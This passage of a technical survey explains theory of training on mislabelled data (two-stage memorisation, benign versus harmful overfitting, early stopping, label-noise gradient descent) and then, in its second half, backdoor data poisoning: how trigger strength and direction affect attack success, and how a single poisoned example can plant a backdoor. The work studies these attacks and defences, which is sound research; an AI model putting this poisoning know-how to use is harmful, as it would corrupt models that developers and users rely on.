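The same pattern appears well outside those limits. Han and colleagues trained the two-layer network on 100 synthetic examples with d = 2,000, n·SNR² = 20 and 10% of labels flipped. Here d is below n² = 10,000, so the proof does not apply. Accuracy on the flipped examples, measured against their wrong labels, still dropped to zero and then gradually rose, and their noise coefficients overtook the signal.

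They also trained VGG, a standard deep image network, on the aeroplane and car images in CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the flipped labels again fell at first and later rose to 100%. A tool that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction highlighted wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41 (an epoch is one pass through the data). At epochs 81 and 121, it highlighted scattered parts of the background. Such maps are suggestive at best, but the accuracy curves match the two stages.

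### Test inputs that reuse training noise

After the second stage, the theorem puts the test error at

0.5·min(τ₊, τ₋) or more

When 10% of the training labels in each class are flipped, the network misclassifies at least 5% of test inputs.

The bound depends on an unusual choice of test data. Each test input has one patch containing the correct signal and another containing the noise patch of a randomly chosen training example plus fresh noise. Han and colleagues intend this to imitate spurious features, such as backgrounds that appear in both training and test photographs without determining the class.

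Half the training examples belong to class +1, and a fraction τ₊ of those have flipped labels, so a test input from that class borrows its patch from a flipped example with probability τ₊/2. The network has memorised the label −1 for such a patch, with a noise coefficient larger than γ, so it predicts −1. The fresh noise makes little difference because it barely overlaps with what the filters have stored. The same reasoning gives τ₋/2 for class −1, and the bound is the smaller of the two.

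Entirely fresh noise gives a different answer. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the same kind of network and data, with a small flip rate p, but drew new noise patches for the test inputs. They also flipped test labels at the rate p, so even a perfect classifier would have an error of p. They proved that the training loss goes to nearly zero and that

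if n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ⁴d, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ⁴d))

if n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σ⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are fixed constants. The first case is benign overfitting. In the second case the overfitting is harmful, and the network gets the true class wrong for more than 10% of new inputs.

The boundary follows from comparing two responses. A fresh noise patch overlaps slightly with each of the n stored patches, with random signs, and these overlaps add up to a response of about ρ√(n/d). The response to the signal is γ, which is about n·SNR²·ρ when few labels are flipped. The square of their ratio is

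(n·SNR²)²·(d/n) = n·d·SNR⁴ = n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d)

which is exactly the quantity in the theorem. Overfitting becomes harmful when random overlaps with memorised patches are as strong as the signal.

A network can therefore memorise noise more than it learns the signal and still predict well. Kou and colleagues assume a weaker signal than the two-stage theorem does, with n·SNR² well below 1. The noise coefficients then outgrow the signal coefficients from the start, and the network fits wrong labels about as quickly as correct ones, with no stage in which it ignores the wrong ones. But if d is large enough compared with n, a new input hardly activates any of the stored patches, and even a small signal coefficient is enough to determine the prediction.

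The two-stage theorem requires a stronger signal, so its networks would probably also do well on fresh noise. With n·SNR² of constant order and d above n², the quantity n·d·SNR⁴ is at least of order n. Kou and colleagues' theorem does not cover signals that strong, so this prediction is an extrapolation. If it is right, the errors that Han and colleagues proved must occur come almost entirely from test inputs that resemble particular mislabelled training examples. The frequency of such resemblances in real test data, such as near-duplicates or repeated backgrounds, probably matters as much as the flip rate.

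### Benign and harmful overfitting

Cao and colleagues had found the first such boundary for a convolutional network trained with all labels correct. The network's hidden units raise positive inputs to a power q above 2. If n·SNR^q is large enough, the network learns the signal, its noise coefficients stay close to zero, and both training and test loss become small. If n·SNR^q is too small, the network fits the training set by memorising noise patches, and the test loss stays above a constant. Harmful overfitting can therefore occur even when every label is correct.

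The boundary also depends on the type of hidden unit. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, studied units that square positive inputs, and showed that standard training fails when n·SNR² is small. The table applies each criterion to the same data, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Hidden unit | Quantity that should be large | Value for n = 100, d = 1,000,000, SNR = 0.05 |
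|---|---|---|
| max(0, z) (Kou and colleagues) | n·d·SNR⁴ | 625 |
| max(0, z)² (Huang and colleagues) | n·SNR² | 0.25 |
| max(0, z)³ (Cao and colleagues) | n·SNR³ | 0.0125 |

Only the first network should overfit benignly on this data. With squared or cubed units, the gradient in a direction grows with the response in that direction, so a direction with a larger early response also grows faster. If the response to noise is larger early on, the network fits the training set before the response to the signal has grown much. Plain ReLU units have a constant gradient once they are active, so the response to the signal keeps growing even while the response to noise is larger.

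### What a larger network changes

These boundaries between benign and harmful overfitting do not depend on the number of filters, m. Cao and colleagues needed d to grow with a power of m, which effectively capped the network's width. Kou and colleagues removed that cap and require only that m exceed a multiple of log n.

Deeper networks do show an effect of width. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, flipped 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and trained versions of one residual network that differed only in width. The wider networks had higher validation accuracy at the end of training, and extra width helped the narrowest networks most. The best validation accuracy reached during training barely changed with width. Extra width thus reduced the damage from memorising wrong labels without improving what the network had learned before it memorised them.

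Their theory concerns a linear classifier with r parameters per training example, where r is fixed and above 1. The inputs again consist of a class signal plus random noise, here added together, and a fraction τ of the labels is flipped. If the classifier fits all the labels, its error on true classes is at least

(τ/cr)·exp(−cr/τ)

or about 2.3%, whichever is smaller, where c is a fixed constant. More data doesn't remove this error if the model grows in proportion. The bound does shrink as r increases, which is consistent with the experiments, although a smaller lower bound does not prove a smaller error.

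It is also unclear whether r corresponds to width. A linear classifier has one parameter per input dimension, so r is the same as d/n, which also helps in Kou and colleagues' result. Widening an image network adds parameters without changing the input dimension. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the parameter count in their linear model relates to the count in a neural network.

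The same comparison may explain a difference between two standard datasets. Wen and colleagues found that a residual network trained on the original CIFAR-10 labels could fit the training set without losing validation performance. On ImageNet, a larger residual network's validation performance peaked midway through a 500-epoch run and then declined. That network had roughly ten parameters per image, and ImageNet has many wrong or ambiguous labels, so they suspect label errors are the cause. When they flipped labels in CIFAR-10, validation accuracy also rose and then fell, more sharply at higher flip rates.

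### Stopping early and keeping low-loss examples

The two stages justify two common ways of dealing with wrong labels. One is early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted everything. If training stops at the end of the first stage, Han and colleagues proved that the test error is at most

exp(−d/(C′n))

for some constant C′. This is tiny when d is much larger than n. It holds even for test inputs with reused noise patches, because every signal coefficient is still larger than every noise coefficient and no borrowed patch can reverse the prediction. With further training on the same data, the error rises to at least half the smaller flip rate.

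The other method trains only on examples with a low loss, assuming their labels are more likely to be correct. At the end of the first stage, the loss separates the two groups perfectly. Correct examples have positive margins, so their losses are below log 2, and flipped examples have negative margins, so their losses are above it. With the earlier values of 2 for the signal coefficient and 0.5 for the noise coefficients, the loss is about 0.08 for correct examples and 1.70 for flipped ones. Later the separation disappears, because the network fits the wrong labels too.

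Both methods need to know when the first stage ends, and nobody can calculate that time for a real dataset. Han and colleagues suggest using the point at which accuracy on held-out validation data peaks. The validation labels don't have to be perfect. If a fraction τ of them is flipped at random in both classes, a true accuracy of a appears as

τ + (1 − 2τ)·a

which peaks at the same time as a itself, although random variation in a small validation set can hide the peak.

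The guarantees also require n·SNR² to be large enough. In the weak-signal regime of Kou and colleagues, the network fits correct and flipped labels at roughly the same rate, so neither the time nor the loss distinguishes them. This may be one reason low-loss selection works on some datasets but fails on others with a similar share of wrong labels.

The proof also does not cover labels that an attacker chooses to flip. It relies on each mislabelled example having its own noise patch, so that the network has to memorise these examples one by one. If an attacker gave them a common pattern, such as a trigger, they would all contribute to the same coefficient, which could grow as quickly as the signal's. In that case, the mislabelled examples would have low losses early in training.

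### Flipping labels afresh at each step

Deliberately adding wrong labels can improve learning when the signal is weak. Huang and colleagues started with correct labels, squared units and a small n·SNR², the setting in which standard training memorises noise. They then used label-noise gradient descent, which flips each label with a small probability p at every step, independently of earlier steps.

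| Training method | Final training loss | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient descent | As close to zero as desired | At least 24% |
| Labels flipped afresh at each step | Stays above a constant | At most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) |

Here C is a constant, and d must be much larger than n² for the second bound to be small. Both results use fresh noise patches in the test inputs.

The flips limit how much the network can memorise. Once it fits an example well, a step with the correct label changes the weights very little, but a step with the flipped label gives a large gradient in the opposite direction. For a single example, the two effects balance on average when

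(1 − p)/(1 + e^M) = p/(1 + e^−M), which gives M = log((1 − p)/p)

where M is the margin. With p = 10%, that is about 2.2. Standard training has no such balance point and keeps increasing the margin. A flip reverses the whole update to that example's noise coefficient, but only one of the many contributions to the shared signal coefficient. Huang and colleagues proved that the noise coefficients stay below a constant level while the signal grows rapidly. The procedure does need more steps than standard training takes to fit the data.

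They also tested it with a VGG network on part of CIFAR-10, adding noise to the fine detail of the images. Training with fresh flips gave higher test accuracy than standard training, and the advantage grew as they added more noise.

A fixed set of wrong labels has the opposite effect because the network can memorise them. If 10% of the labels are permanently wrong, each of those examples pushes its noise coefficient in the same direction at every step until the network fits the wrong label. With fresh flips at a rate of 10%, the average share of wrong labels per step is the same, but every example has its correct label in about nine steps out of ten, so the network cannot bring the loss to zero by memorising wrong labels. Huang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the underlying labels are all correct, so it does not show that fresh flips would repair a dataset whose labels are already wrong.

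## A backdoor in a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, one can almost completely calculate the effect of mislabelled examples that share a trigger. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) found that strengthening the trigger in the training data helps the attacker only up to a point. Beyond it, the backdoor weakens and accuracy on clean inputs tends to improve.

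### Two Gaussian classes and a trigger

Each clean input x is a list of p numbers. Half the inputs have the label y = +1, half have y = −1, and

x = yμ + noise

The noise is Gaussian, with the same covariance matrix S in both classes. S describes how much the noise varies in each direction and which coordinates vary together. In two dimensions, the classes would look like two clouds of the same shape, centred at μ and −μ.

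The attacker takes some examples from class −1, adds αv to each input and changes the label to +1. The unit vector v is the trigger's direction, and α is its strength. For photographs, v could be a small patch in one corner and α its brightness. Since ε is the corrupted fraction of the whole training set and class −1 makes up half of that set, the attacker corrupts a fraction 2ε of class −1. At ε = 5%, that is one example in ten.

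The classifier computes θ·x and predicts +1 if the result is positive. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² on large weights. Squared loss is ½(y − θ·x)² for each example, so its target outputs are +1 and −1.

Two numbers describe most of what the classifier has learned: the clean alignment h_μ = θ·μ and the trigger alignment h_v = θ·v. Clean inputs from class −1 have an average output of −h_μ, and a trigger of strength α_test adds α_test·h_v to it. If σ is the standard deviation of the output within a class, then

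clean accuracy = Φ(h_μ/σ)

attack success rate = Φ((α_test·h_v − h_μ)/σ)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t.

Flynn and colleagues keep α_test fixed and vary α, the trigger's strength in the training data. An attacker may have little control over the trigger's strength at test time, for example the size of a sticker on a stop sign, but can put a stronger version into the training set. They also assume that v is almost at right angles to μ, which is true of nearly all pairs of directions when p is large.

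### Why the trigger alignment peaks

A poisoned training example has an average output of αh_v − h_μ and a target of +1, so it falls short by 1 + h_μ − αh_v. Suppose the noise along v has variance s² and is independent of the noise in other directions, and the penalty λ is negligible. With plenty of data, training settles where

εα(1 + h_μ − αh_v) = s²h_v

The left side is the benefit of a little more weight on v, which brings the poisoned examples closer to their target. The right side is the cost, because weight on v also amplifies the ordinary noise in that direction, and that noise affects every output. Solving for h_v gives

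h_v = εα(1 + h_μ)/(s² + εα²)

The numerator grows with α and the denominator with α². Strengthening a weak trigger therefore increases the weight the classifier gives it. When the trigger is very strong, a small weight is enough to reach the target, and h_v is roughly (1 + h_μ)/α. A test trigger of ordinary size then has little effect.

The clean alignment h_μ also depends on α. Eliminating it leads to Flynn and colleagues' general formula for squared loss,

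h_v = Aα/(B + Cα²)

A = ε·τg_vv·(1 + 2(1 − ε)·τg_μμ)

B = 1 + τg_μμ

C = ε·τg_vv·(1 + (1 − ε)·τg_μμ)

Here g_vv = v·(λI + τS)⁻¹v, where I is the identity matrix, and g_μμ is the same expression with μ in place of v. Each is larger when the data vary less along the corresponding vector. The factor τ, between 0 and 1, corrects for the limited amount of training data and does not depend on α. In the simple case above, τg_vv is 1/s².

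The slope of h_v is A(B − Cα²)/(B + Cα²)², which is positive until α² = B/C and negative afterwards. For small ε, the peak lies close to

α = 1/√(ε·τg_vv)

This example assumes τg_μμ = τg_vv = 1, which holds, for example, when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, μ has length 1 and λ is negligible. At ε = 5%, B is 2 and C is 0.0975, so trigger alignment peaks at α = √20.5, or about 4.5. At ε = 0.5%, C is about 0.01 and the peak moves to about α = 14. The maximum trigger alignment falls from 0.164 to 0.053, roughly in proportion to √ε. So if the dataset grows tenfold while the poison count stays the same, the highest trigger alignment the attacker can achieve falls by a factor of about three.

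Past the peak, adding more poisoned examples hardly increases the trigger alignment. At α = 20, the alignment stays at about 0.07 as ε rises from 5% to 20%, because the classifier already fits the poisoned examples almost perfectly.

The formulas give these values for the same example with ε = 5%, a test trigger of strength 3 and three training examples per input dimension:

| Training trigger α | Trigger alignment | Clean alignment | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
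|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 26% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 37% | 73.8% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 45% | 73.8% |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 51% | 74.3% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 44% | 75.2% |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 35% | 75.7% |

The two classes overlap heavily, so even an unpoisoned classifier would misclassify 24% of the triggered inputs. Poisoning is slightly less effective with α = 20 than with α = 1. The success rate doesn't have to peak at exactly the same α as the trigger alignment, since h_μ and σ also change with α, but here the two peaks nearly coincide.

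Earlier theories did not find this peak because they used the same trigger in training and at test time. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, studied inputs with no class signal. With negligible regularisation, the average output on triggered inputs was proportional to εα²/(1 + εα²), which rises with α and then levels off. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, used the two-class model and found that a linear classifier's attack success rate also rises with εα² towards a ceiling, which is about 98% for classes as close together as in the example. These results are compatible with a peak, because the product αh_v keeps growing while h_v falls. Whether the peak appears depends on whether the attacker can also use the stronger trigger at test time.

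### Clean accuracy and the number of dimensions

Clean examples raise the clean alignment during training, while poisoned ones lower it in proportion to how far they fall short of their target. In the example with ε = 5%, the average shortfall is 1.45 with no trigger, 0.73 at α = 4.5 and 0.07 at α = 20. A strong trigger therefore lets the classifier fit the poisoned examples while keeping what it has learned from the clean ones.

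When α = 0, the attack is ordinary label flipping. It multiplies the clean alignment by 1 − 2ε, as random flips do with two classes, and here lowers it from 0.5 to 0.45. As α grows, the clean alignment recovers to about 0.487. Flynn and colleagues proved that for squared loss, the clean alignment always increases with α, apart from terms that vanish as p and n grow.

A higher clean alignment doesn't automatically mean higher accuracy. Doubling all the weights doubles both h_μ and σ, and no prediction changes. The alignment matters only if part of σ stays the same when h_μ grows. If μ and v are both directions in which the noise varies independently of the rest, then

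σ² = (s_μ²/‖μ‖²)·h_μ² + s²·h_v² + ζ

where s_μ² is the noise variance along μ. The first term comes from noise along μ and the second from noise along v. The last term, ζ, comes from errors in estimating the weights. A classifier trained on n examples has small accidental weights in all p directions, and together they add a variance proportional to p/n. Flynn and colleagues call this the noise floor. When h_μ rises, the class signal stands out more clearly above it.

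The paper lets the number of dimensions, p, and the number of examples, n, grow together at a fixed ratio. Most older theory assumes that n is much larger than p, which makes the noise floor vanish. In the paper's calculation for two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, with p/n of about 0.32, the noise floor accounted for about 20% of the output variance, the class signal for about 80%, and the trigger for less than 1%.

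With unlimited data, clean accuracy in the worked example starts at 84.1% with no trigger, dips to 82.7% near α = 4.5 and returns to 84.1% for very strong triggers. There is no noise floor, so the only extra noise comes from the weight on v, and accuracy is lowest where that weight is largest. The claim that stronger triggers improve clean accuracy therefore depends on the noise floor being large compared with the trigger's contribution. That was true for the CIFAR-10 calculation, but the proof covers only the alignment.

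### The direction of the trigger

At any fixed α, the trigger alignment increases with g_vv. If the noise along v is independent of the noise in other directions, g_vv = 1/(λ + τs²), so the most damaging trigger lies along the direction in which the clean data vary least. Weight in that direction does the classifier little harm, because there is little ordinary noise to amplify.

In the worked example, halving the standard deviation along v from 1 to 0.5 doubles the maximum trigger alignment from 0.164 to 0.328 and moves the peak from α = 4.5 to about 2.3. With the same test trigger of strength 3 and the same number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate at the peak rises from 51% to 76%. If clean data did not vary along v at all, even one poisoned example could be enough (see the next section).

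When directions are correlated and λ is small, the relevant quantity is the variation along v that the rest of the input does not predict. The brightness of a corner patch varies a lot between photographs, but the neighbouring pixels usually predict it well. A patch that differs from its surroundings can therefore be much more unusual than the overall variance in patch brightness suggests.

The result about direction is older than the one about strength. Wang, Kundu and colleagues proved it in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023). For Gaussian classes and a trigger of a given length, pointing the trigger in the direction of least variance minimises the poisoned model's error rates on both clean and triggered data as the sample grows, where the attacker's label counts as correct for triggered inputs. In their theory a longer trigger always helps,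 but they too used the same trigger in training and at test time.

Wang and colleagues also simulated two-dimensional data with 100 training examples, 20% of them poisoned. The attack worked best when the trigger was at right angles to the line between the class means. That was also the direction of least variance, so the simulation cannot show which property mattered.

Seddik and Seddik's formula also implies that a linear classifier requires a stronger trigger when the variance along v is higher. For a given success rate, the required strength is proportional to the standard deviation along v, at least when the component along v varies independently of the rest. They write that high-variance directions are easier for the attacker to exploit, but this contradicts their formula.

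### Other losses and deep networks

Most classifiers use logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·θ·x)), or something close to it. Squared loss penalises an output that overshoots its target, whereas logistic loss keeps falling as the output moves further to the correct side. Flynn and colleagues proved that the trigger alignment still peaks at a finite α for a broad family of convex losses that includes logistic loss. Under logistic loss, the alignment falls at least as fast as (log α)/α for large α. The proof gives no formula for the peak's position and does not rule out smaller peaks elsewhere.

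Flynn and colleagues proved less about clean alignment. As α grows, the classifier trained on unlimited data approaches the one that clean examples alone would produce. If a weight of 1/√α along v is added to this clean-only classifier, the trigger raises the outputs of poisoned examples by α/√α = √α, which grows without limit, so their loss vanishes. Meanwhile, the added weight shrinks to zero and hardly affects the clean examples. Since the modified classifier does almost as well as possible on both groups, the best one must end up close to it. They also showed that one step of gradient descent from the clean-only classifier lowers the clean alignment at every α. This is consistent with a gradual recovery as α increases but does not prove that the recovery is steady.

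| Result | Squared loss | Logistic and similar losses | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backdoor is strongest at a finite α | Proved for trigger alignment, with a formula for the peak | Proved for trigger alignment, without a formula | Observed |
| Clean performance improves with α | Proved for clean alignment | Limit proved for unlimited data; steady rise observed | Observed |
| The least-variance direction does most damage | Proved for trigger alignment | Observed | Observed |

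Flynn and colleagues checked the predictions on the aeroplane and car images in CIFAR-10. They used about 9,600 training images with 3,072 numbers each, and poisoned 5% of them, all aeroplanes relabelled as cars. The trigger was a 2 × 2 pixel patch in the top-left corner. They trained with 20 trigger strengths from 0 to 1.5 and always tested with a strength of 0.5, which changes each colour value in the patch by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged the results over 25 runs.

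With logistic regression, clean accuracy rose as the training trigger got stronger, while the trigger alignment peaked and then declined. Synthetic Gaussian data with the same means and covariance gave nearly the same curves as the photographs, and both closely matched the theory. This is good evidence that the Gaussian assumption introduces little error for a linear classifier, at least on these two classes.

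ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, showed the same pattern in clean accuracy and attack success rate. In a separate test, Flynn and colleagues used 20 trigger directions, from those in which the photographs vary least to those in which they vary most, with a trigger strength of 0.5 in both training and testing. The attack was most effective in the low-variance directions. No proof covers ResNet-18, which learns its own features instead of working with the raw pixels.

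## A backdoor from a single example

If clean data never vary in some direction, one poisoned example is enough to plant a backdoor in a linear model without changing its predictions on clean data. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved this for classification and regression in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*. They also proved that one example can work when the data vary in every direction, if its magnitude is large enough. A 2026 revision extended that result to some neural networks.

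### Clean points on a line

Take four clean examples in two dimensions, all on the horizontal axis. The points (−2, 0) and (−1, 0) have the label −1, while (1, 0) and (2, 0) have the label +1. Training a linear classifier with weights θ minimises

½‖θ‖² + C·Σ max(0, 1 − y·θ·x)

The sum is the hinge loss, which is zero for an example whose output is at least 1 on the correct side. The constant C sets how much fitting the data matters compared with keeping the weights small. With C = 1, the best weights are θ = (1, 0).

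We now add one poisoned example at (0, 2) with the label +1. The clean examples involve only θ₁ and the poisoned one only θ₂, so the loss splits into two separate problems. The first still gives θ₁ = 1. For the second, minimising ½θ₂² + max(0, 1 − 2θ₂) gives θ₂ = 0.5. The decision boundary has tilted, but it still crosses the horizontal axis at the origin, and the output for every clean input is unchanged. An attacker can now switch the prediction for (−2, 0) by adding more than 4 to its second coordinate.

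The same split works in any number of dimensions if all clean inputs have a zero component along some direction v. Nothing but the penalty opposes a weight placed there. If the poisoned example has length r along v, the weight settles at

Cr if r is at most 1/√C, and 1/r if r is larger

Peinemann and colleagues require r > 1/√C, which guarantees that the poisoned example's output reaches 1. A shorter example also creates a weaker backdoor. As r grows, the weight peaks at r = 1/√C and then declines, much as the trigger alignment did in Flynn and colleagues' model.

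The required length doesn't depend on the number of clean examples, n, as long as C is fixed. But many training programs average the loss over examples and add a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², which is equivalent to setting C = 1/(λn). The requirement then becomes r > √(λn). With λ = 0.01, this threshold is 10 for ten thousand examples and 100 for a million.

Regression needs a longer example because the gradient of squared loss shrinks as the output approaches its target, whereas the gradient of the hinge loss stays at full size until the output reaches 1. If the target is 1 and the attacker wants an output of at least 0.9, an example longer than 3/√C is enough. To get an exact output at test time, the attacker also has to adjust the trigger to each input. In the proof, the attacker does this by querying the trained model. In Peinemann and colleagues' experiments, an attacker without such access got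 similar results by using the labels as estimates of the model's outputs.

### When the data vary in every direction

If the clean inputs leave no direction unused, the attacker can pick a direction at random. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every clean input. The attacker doesn't need to see any training examples, but has to know n, C, the type of model, the training algorithm, and upper bounds on the length of clean inputs (R) and the size of the model's outputs (B). Earlier proofs for a single example assumed that the attacker knew the whole training set. The gradient is a sum over examples, so such an attacker can choose an example whose gradient cancels the rest at any desired model.

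Let κ be the largest cosine, in absolute value, between the random direction and any clean input. Suppose the trained classifier's output on the poisoned example x_p were below 1. The slope of the loss along x_p would then be less than

1 + C·nκR·r − C·r²

If this is negative, moving the weights slightly towards x_p lowers the loss, so the classifier wasn't optimal after all. The poisoned example's own pull grows with r² and the combined resistance of the clean examples only with r, so a long enough example always wins. Solving for r gives

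r > ½(nκR + √(n²κ²R² + 4/C))

The required length can be very large. For 10,000 images with 3,072 numbers each, κ is below about 0.09 with 99% probability. With R = C = 1, the poisoned example has to be nearly 900 times as long as the longest clean input. If nothing limits the size of an input, one example can plant the backdoor, just as one large enough value can distort the mean of n numbers.

This is a worst case, in which every clean example counteracts the poisoned one as strongly as possible. The squared-loss formula for two Gaussian classes suggests a much smaller figure. If the noise along the trigger has standard deviation s, a single poisoned example of strength s√n is enough to push the average triggered input across the boundary. When the noise is equally strong in all directions, s is about R/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The poisoned example then needs to be only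 about twice as long as a typical clean input.

The guarantee for clean data is also weaker here. Peinemann and colleagues build on the theory of Wang, Kundu and colleagues and measure a model's risk, its expected distance from the best possible predictor. They proved that

risk on clean data ≤ n/(n − 1) × risk on the poisoned mixture

where the mixture contains the poisoned example with probability 1/n. For n = 10,000 the factor is 1.0001. But the right-hand side is the risk of the poisoned model itself, and nothing in the bound keeps that small. If one very long example distorts a linear classifier badly, both sides can be large. The bound therefore doesn't show that the model is as accurate as it would have been without the poison.

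### ReLU networks

The 2026 revision covers ReLU networks of any depth that have no bias terms, the constants that units usually add to their inputs. Under gradient descent with very small steps on squared error, the output on the poisoned example changes at the rate

Σ (yₛ − f(xₛ))·K(x_p, xₛ)

The sum runs over all training examples. K(x_p, xₛ) is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at the two inputs, which measures how much fitting xₛ moves the output at x_p. As before, the poisoned example's own term grows with r² and the clean terms grow with r, so the length that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to n.

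Perpendicular inputs don't stay perpendicular inside such a network. After one wide layer of random weights, two inputs at an angle a have a cosine of about

cos a + (sin a − a·cos a)/π

In a wide, randomly initialized ReLU network, two perpendicular inputs have a cosine similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32, after the first layer and about 0.49 after the second. So a direction that no clean input uses still overlaps with the clean data after the first layer. The proof that clean predictions stay identical applies only to linear models.

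The network theorem also requires very wide layers and only limited changes to each layer's weights during training. This is close to lazy training, so the theorem may not carry over to feature learning.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a large multiple of x_p to an input. Without bias terms, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so a large enough trigger outweighs the rest of the input. A 100% success rate is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because a large enough multiple of any input that the model classifies as +1 would also switch the prediction, even in an unpoisoned model. The poisoned example lets the attacker control the output through a direction that might otherwise have had no effect. In the two-dimensional example, the clean classifier's output did not depend on the second coordinate.

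### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, generalised the idea of an unused direction to any type of classifier. They define memorisation capacity as the largest number k of separate sets of inputs that classifiers of a given type can label in all 2ᵏ ways, with one label per set, while still agreeing with the true classifier on clean data with probability 1.

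If we shift the two −1 points in the two-dimensional example up by 4, weights of (1, 1) label both shifted points +1, and weights of (1, −1) label both −1. Both sets of weights make the same predictions on the clean points, so the capacity is at least 1. In general, if clean inputs occupy only s of d dimensions, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least d − s.

Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor is possible if and only if the capacity is at least 1, where capacity counts only sets that the attacker can produce by adding an allowed trigger to inputs from the other class. A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k backdoors with different triggers. The theorem assumes that some classifier of the given type labels all clean data correctly, that the trigger doesn't change an input's true class, and that the learner returns a classifier with no training errors.

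The number of poisoned examples in their proof doesn't depend on the number of clean ones, so the corrupted fraction can be as small as one likes. But it is far more than one. It is proportional to

(VC + log(1/δ)) / (1 − attack success rate)

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and VC is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers VC is about d, so with 3,072 dimensions and a success rate of 99%, the formula gives roughly 300,000 times an unspecified constant. Manoj and Blum allow the learner to return any classifier that fits the training set, so the attacker needs enough examples to rule out those that fit the poison but resist the trigger on other inputs. Peinemann and colleagues assume a particular loss and penalty, and their attacker can strengthen the trigger at test time.

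Linear classifiers have zero capacity when clean data fill a convex region and triggered inputs must stay inside it, because any change to the boundary within that region changes the prediction for some clean inputs. More flexible classifiers can still have spare capacity in this setting. For example, a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 that is allowed two more sign changes than the true classifier can use them to relabel a single point, which has probability zero under the clean data distribution.

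A limit on the weights can expose a backdoor. In the two-dimensional example, the clean points nearest the boundary are at distance 1, so outputs of at least 1 require θ₁ to be at least 1. If the learner restricts ‖θ‖ to at most 1, then θ₁ must be 1 and θ₂ must be 0. A poisoned example at (−1, 1) with the label +1 then has an output of −1, and the learner can't fit it. Manoj and Blum proved a general version for triggers no longer than the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest clean points. With enough clean and poisoned examples, the failure to fit the training set shows that something is wrong.

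### Bounded corruption

Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. In their model the attacker moves each training input xᵢ by some vector δᵢ, or flips labels with probability β. They proved that stochastic gradient descent still learns an accurate classifier if the total movement

S = Σ‖δᵢ‖

grows more slowly than n. For convex problems, such as linear classification with logistic loss, the reason is simple. Moving an input changes its gradient by a limited amount, and the damage to the final model is roughly proportional to the average of these changes. If S grows like √n, the average movement is 1/√n, which is no larger than the usual error from having limited data.

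They extended this to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in three regimes. The first allows large changes to individual inputs but keeps S small. The second limits the change to each input, and the third limits the flip probability β.

All three regimes assume that inputs have length 1 and that the clean data has a margin γ. To define the margin, let u(z) be a vector of length at most 1, chosen for every possible starting weight vector z of a hidden unit. The score of an input x is the average of u(z)·x over random z, counting only the units that x activates. The clean data has margin γ if some choice of u gives every clean input a score with the correct sign and an absolute value of at least γ. An infinitely wide lazy network could then separate the clean classes by that margin.

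The proof also requires the network to be wide enough but not too wide, with an upper limit that depends on the data. This limit doesn't show that wider networks fail, but when Wang, Mianjy and Arora widened the network in experiments on real poisoned datasets, accuracy on clean test data rose and then fell. Wen and colleagues saw the opposite trend with randomly flipped labels, so the effect of width probably depends on the type of corruption and network.

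The random-direction attack breaks the limit on S. Its guaranteed length grows roughly in proportion to n, so a single example eventually exceeds any budget that grows more slowly than n. The attack along an unused direction can stay well within the limit. In two dimensions, the attacker could have made the poisoned example by moving a genuine +1 example from (1, 0) to (0, 2), a distance of about 2.2. With C fixed, that distance doesn't depend on the number of clean examples.

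The backdoor doesn't contradict the result of Wang, Mianjy and Arora, because they bound the error on clean inputs. The poisoned classifier in two dimensions makes no errors on clean inputs, even though it has a backdoor.

### Normalised inputs and clipped gradients

Many training pipelines rescale inputs, which prevents an attacker from submitting an example hundreds of times longer than the others. If all inputs have length 1, the random-direction theorem requires nκ + 1/C < 1. With 3,072 dimensions, this condition holds only for training sets of fewer than about 20 examples.

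The attack might still work beyond that point with more poisoned examples. If noise is equal in all directions, the Gaussian formula gives a required corrupted fraction of about 1/d for triggers as long as the inputs. With 3,072 dimensions, this is about 3 examples in 10,000, or 330 in a million, so the number of poisoned examples needed grows in proportion to n. Along an unused direction, one example of length 1 is enough at any n, provided that C is fixed and above 1.

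Gradient clipping caps the length of a gradient before it changes the weights. Suppose the learner in the two-dimensional example clips each example's gradient to 0.1 but leaves the penalty alone. The weights then settle at (0.4, 0.1) instead of (1, 0.5). The trigger must exceed 8 instead of 4 to switch the prediction for (−2, 0), but the backdoor survives because no clean example pulls θ₂ back. Clipping should help more where clean data vary in the trigger's direction, since a very long example can no longer outweigh thousands of others. But many programs clip only the combined gradient of a batch, which shortens the step without reducing the poisoned example's share of it.

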